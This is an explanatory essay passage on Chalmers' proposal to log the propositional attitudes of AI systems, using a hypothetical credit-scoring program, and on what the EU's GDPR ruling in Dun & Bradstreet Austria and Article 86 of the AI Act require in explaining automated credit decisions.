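In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that finding a system's concepts is not enough, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system believes a proposition or has it as a goal. A lending program that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that has this as its goal.

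Chalmers therefore wants researchers to look for propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A log for SmartCredit might contain the entry "believes that Lucie is high risk". He calls an active belief like this a judgment. In a neural network, he expects activations to encode judgments and weights to encode lasting beliefs.

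To write such a log, someone has to translate numbers into propositions. Chalmers compares this with a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, how can we work out what he believes, wants and means? Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour. Lewis's interpreter can also use physical facts about what happens inside Karl, but these don't include a list of his beliefs. The interpreter needs principles that connect physical facts to beliefs, and those principles would amount to at least a partial theory of content.

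Even a simple case requires such principles. Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. But in a thermostat that contains a metal strip, the state that corresponds to the temperature also corresponds to how far the strip has bent. Anyone who logs "the temperature is 60 degrees" has assumed that the state represents the room's temperature rather than the strip's bend. They also need to explain why one state represents how things are and another is a goal.

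If externalism is true, a program can't work out the log entries from activations alone. In the example of the two labellers, a program that read only the activations would have to write the same log for both networks. If the labellers' intentions determine what each network represents, one of those logs would be wrong. An accurate logging program would also need information about training and use.

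Chalmers expects researchers to refine everyday notions such as belief and desire as they learn more, and doesn't ask them to wait for a finished theory. He also allows for "generalized" attitudes that a system could have without having a mind. Using these would avoid part of the dispute about whether machines think, but researchers would still have to decide which proposition to write in the log.

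### What European law requires

European judges have had to decide what people can demand when a program affects them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

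The judges held that she had a right under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. By this standard, Lucie's bank would not meet its duty by showing her SmartCredit's calculations.

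*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about the case, says it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation could therefore help a firm meet its duty. If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

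The ruling doesn't require anyone to say that a program makes judgments. The judges refer to the reasons that led to a decision, but a firm can give these by stating which data its program used and how they affected the result. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely plausible. If a program used criminal history, a firm couldn't meet this standard by citing race, even if race predicted the same scores.

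Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a further right when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly affected by the decision may ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. It treats the decision as the organisation's own, so a bank could comply without claiming that its program had judged anyone.
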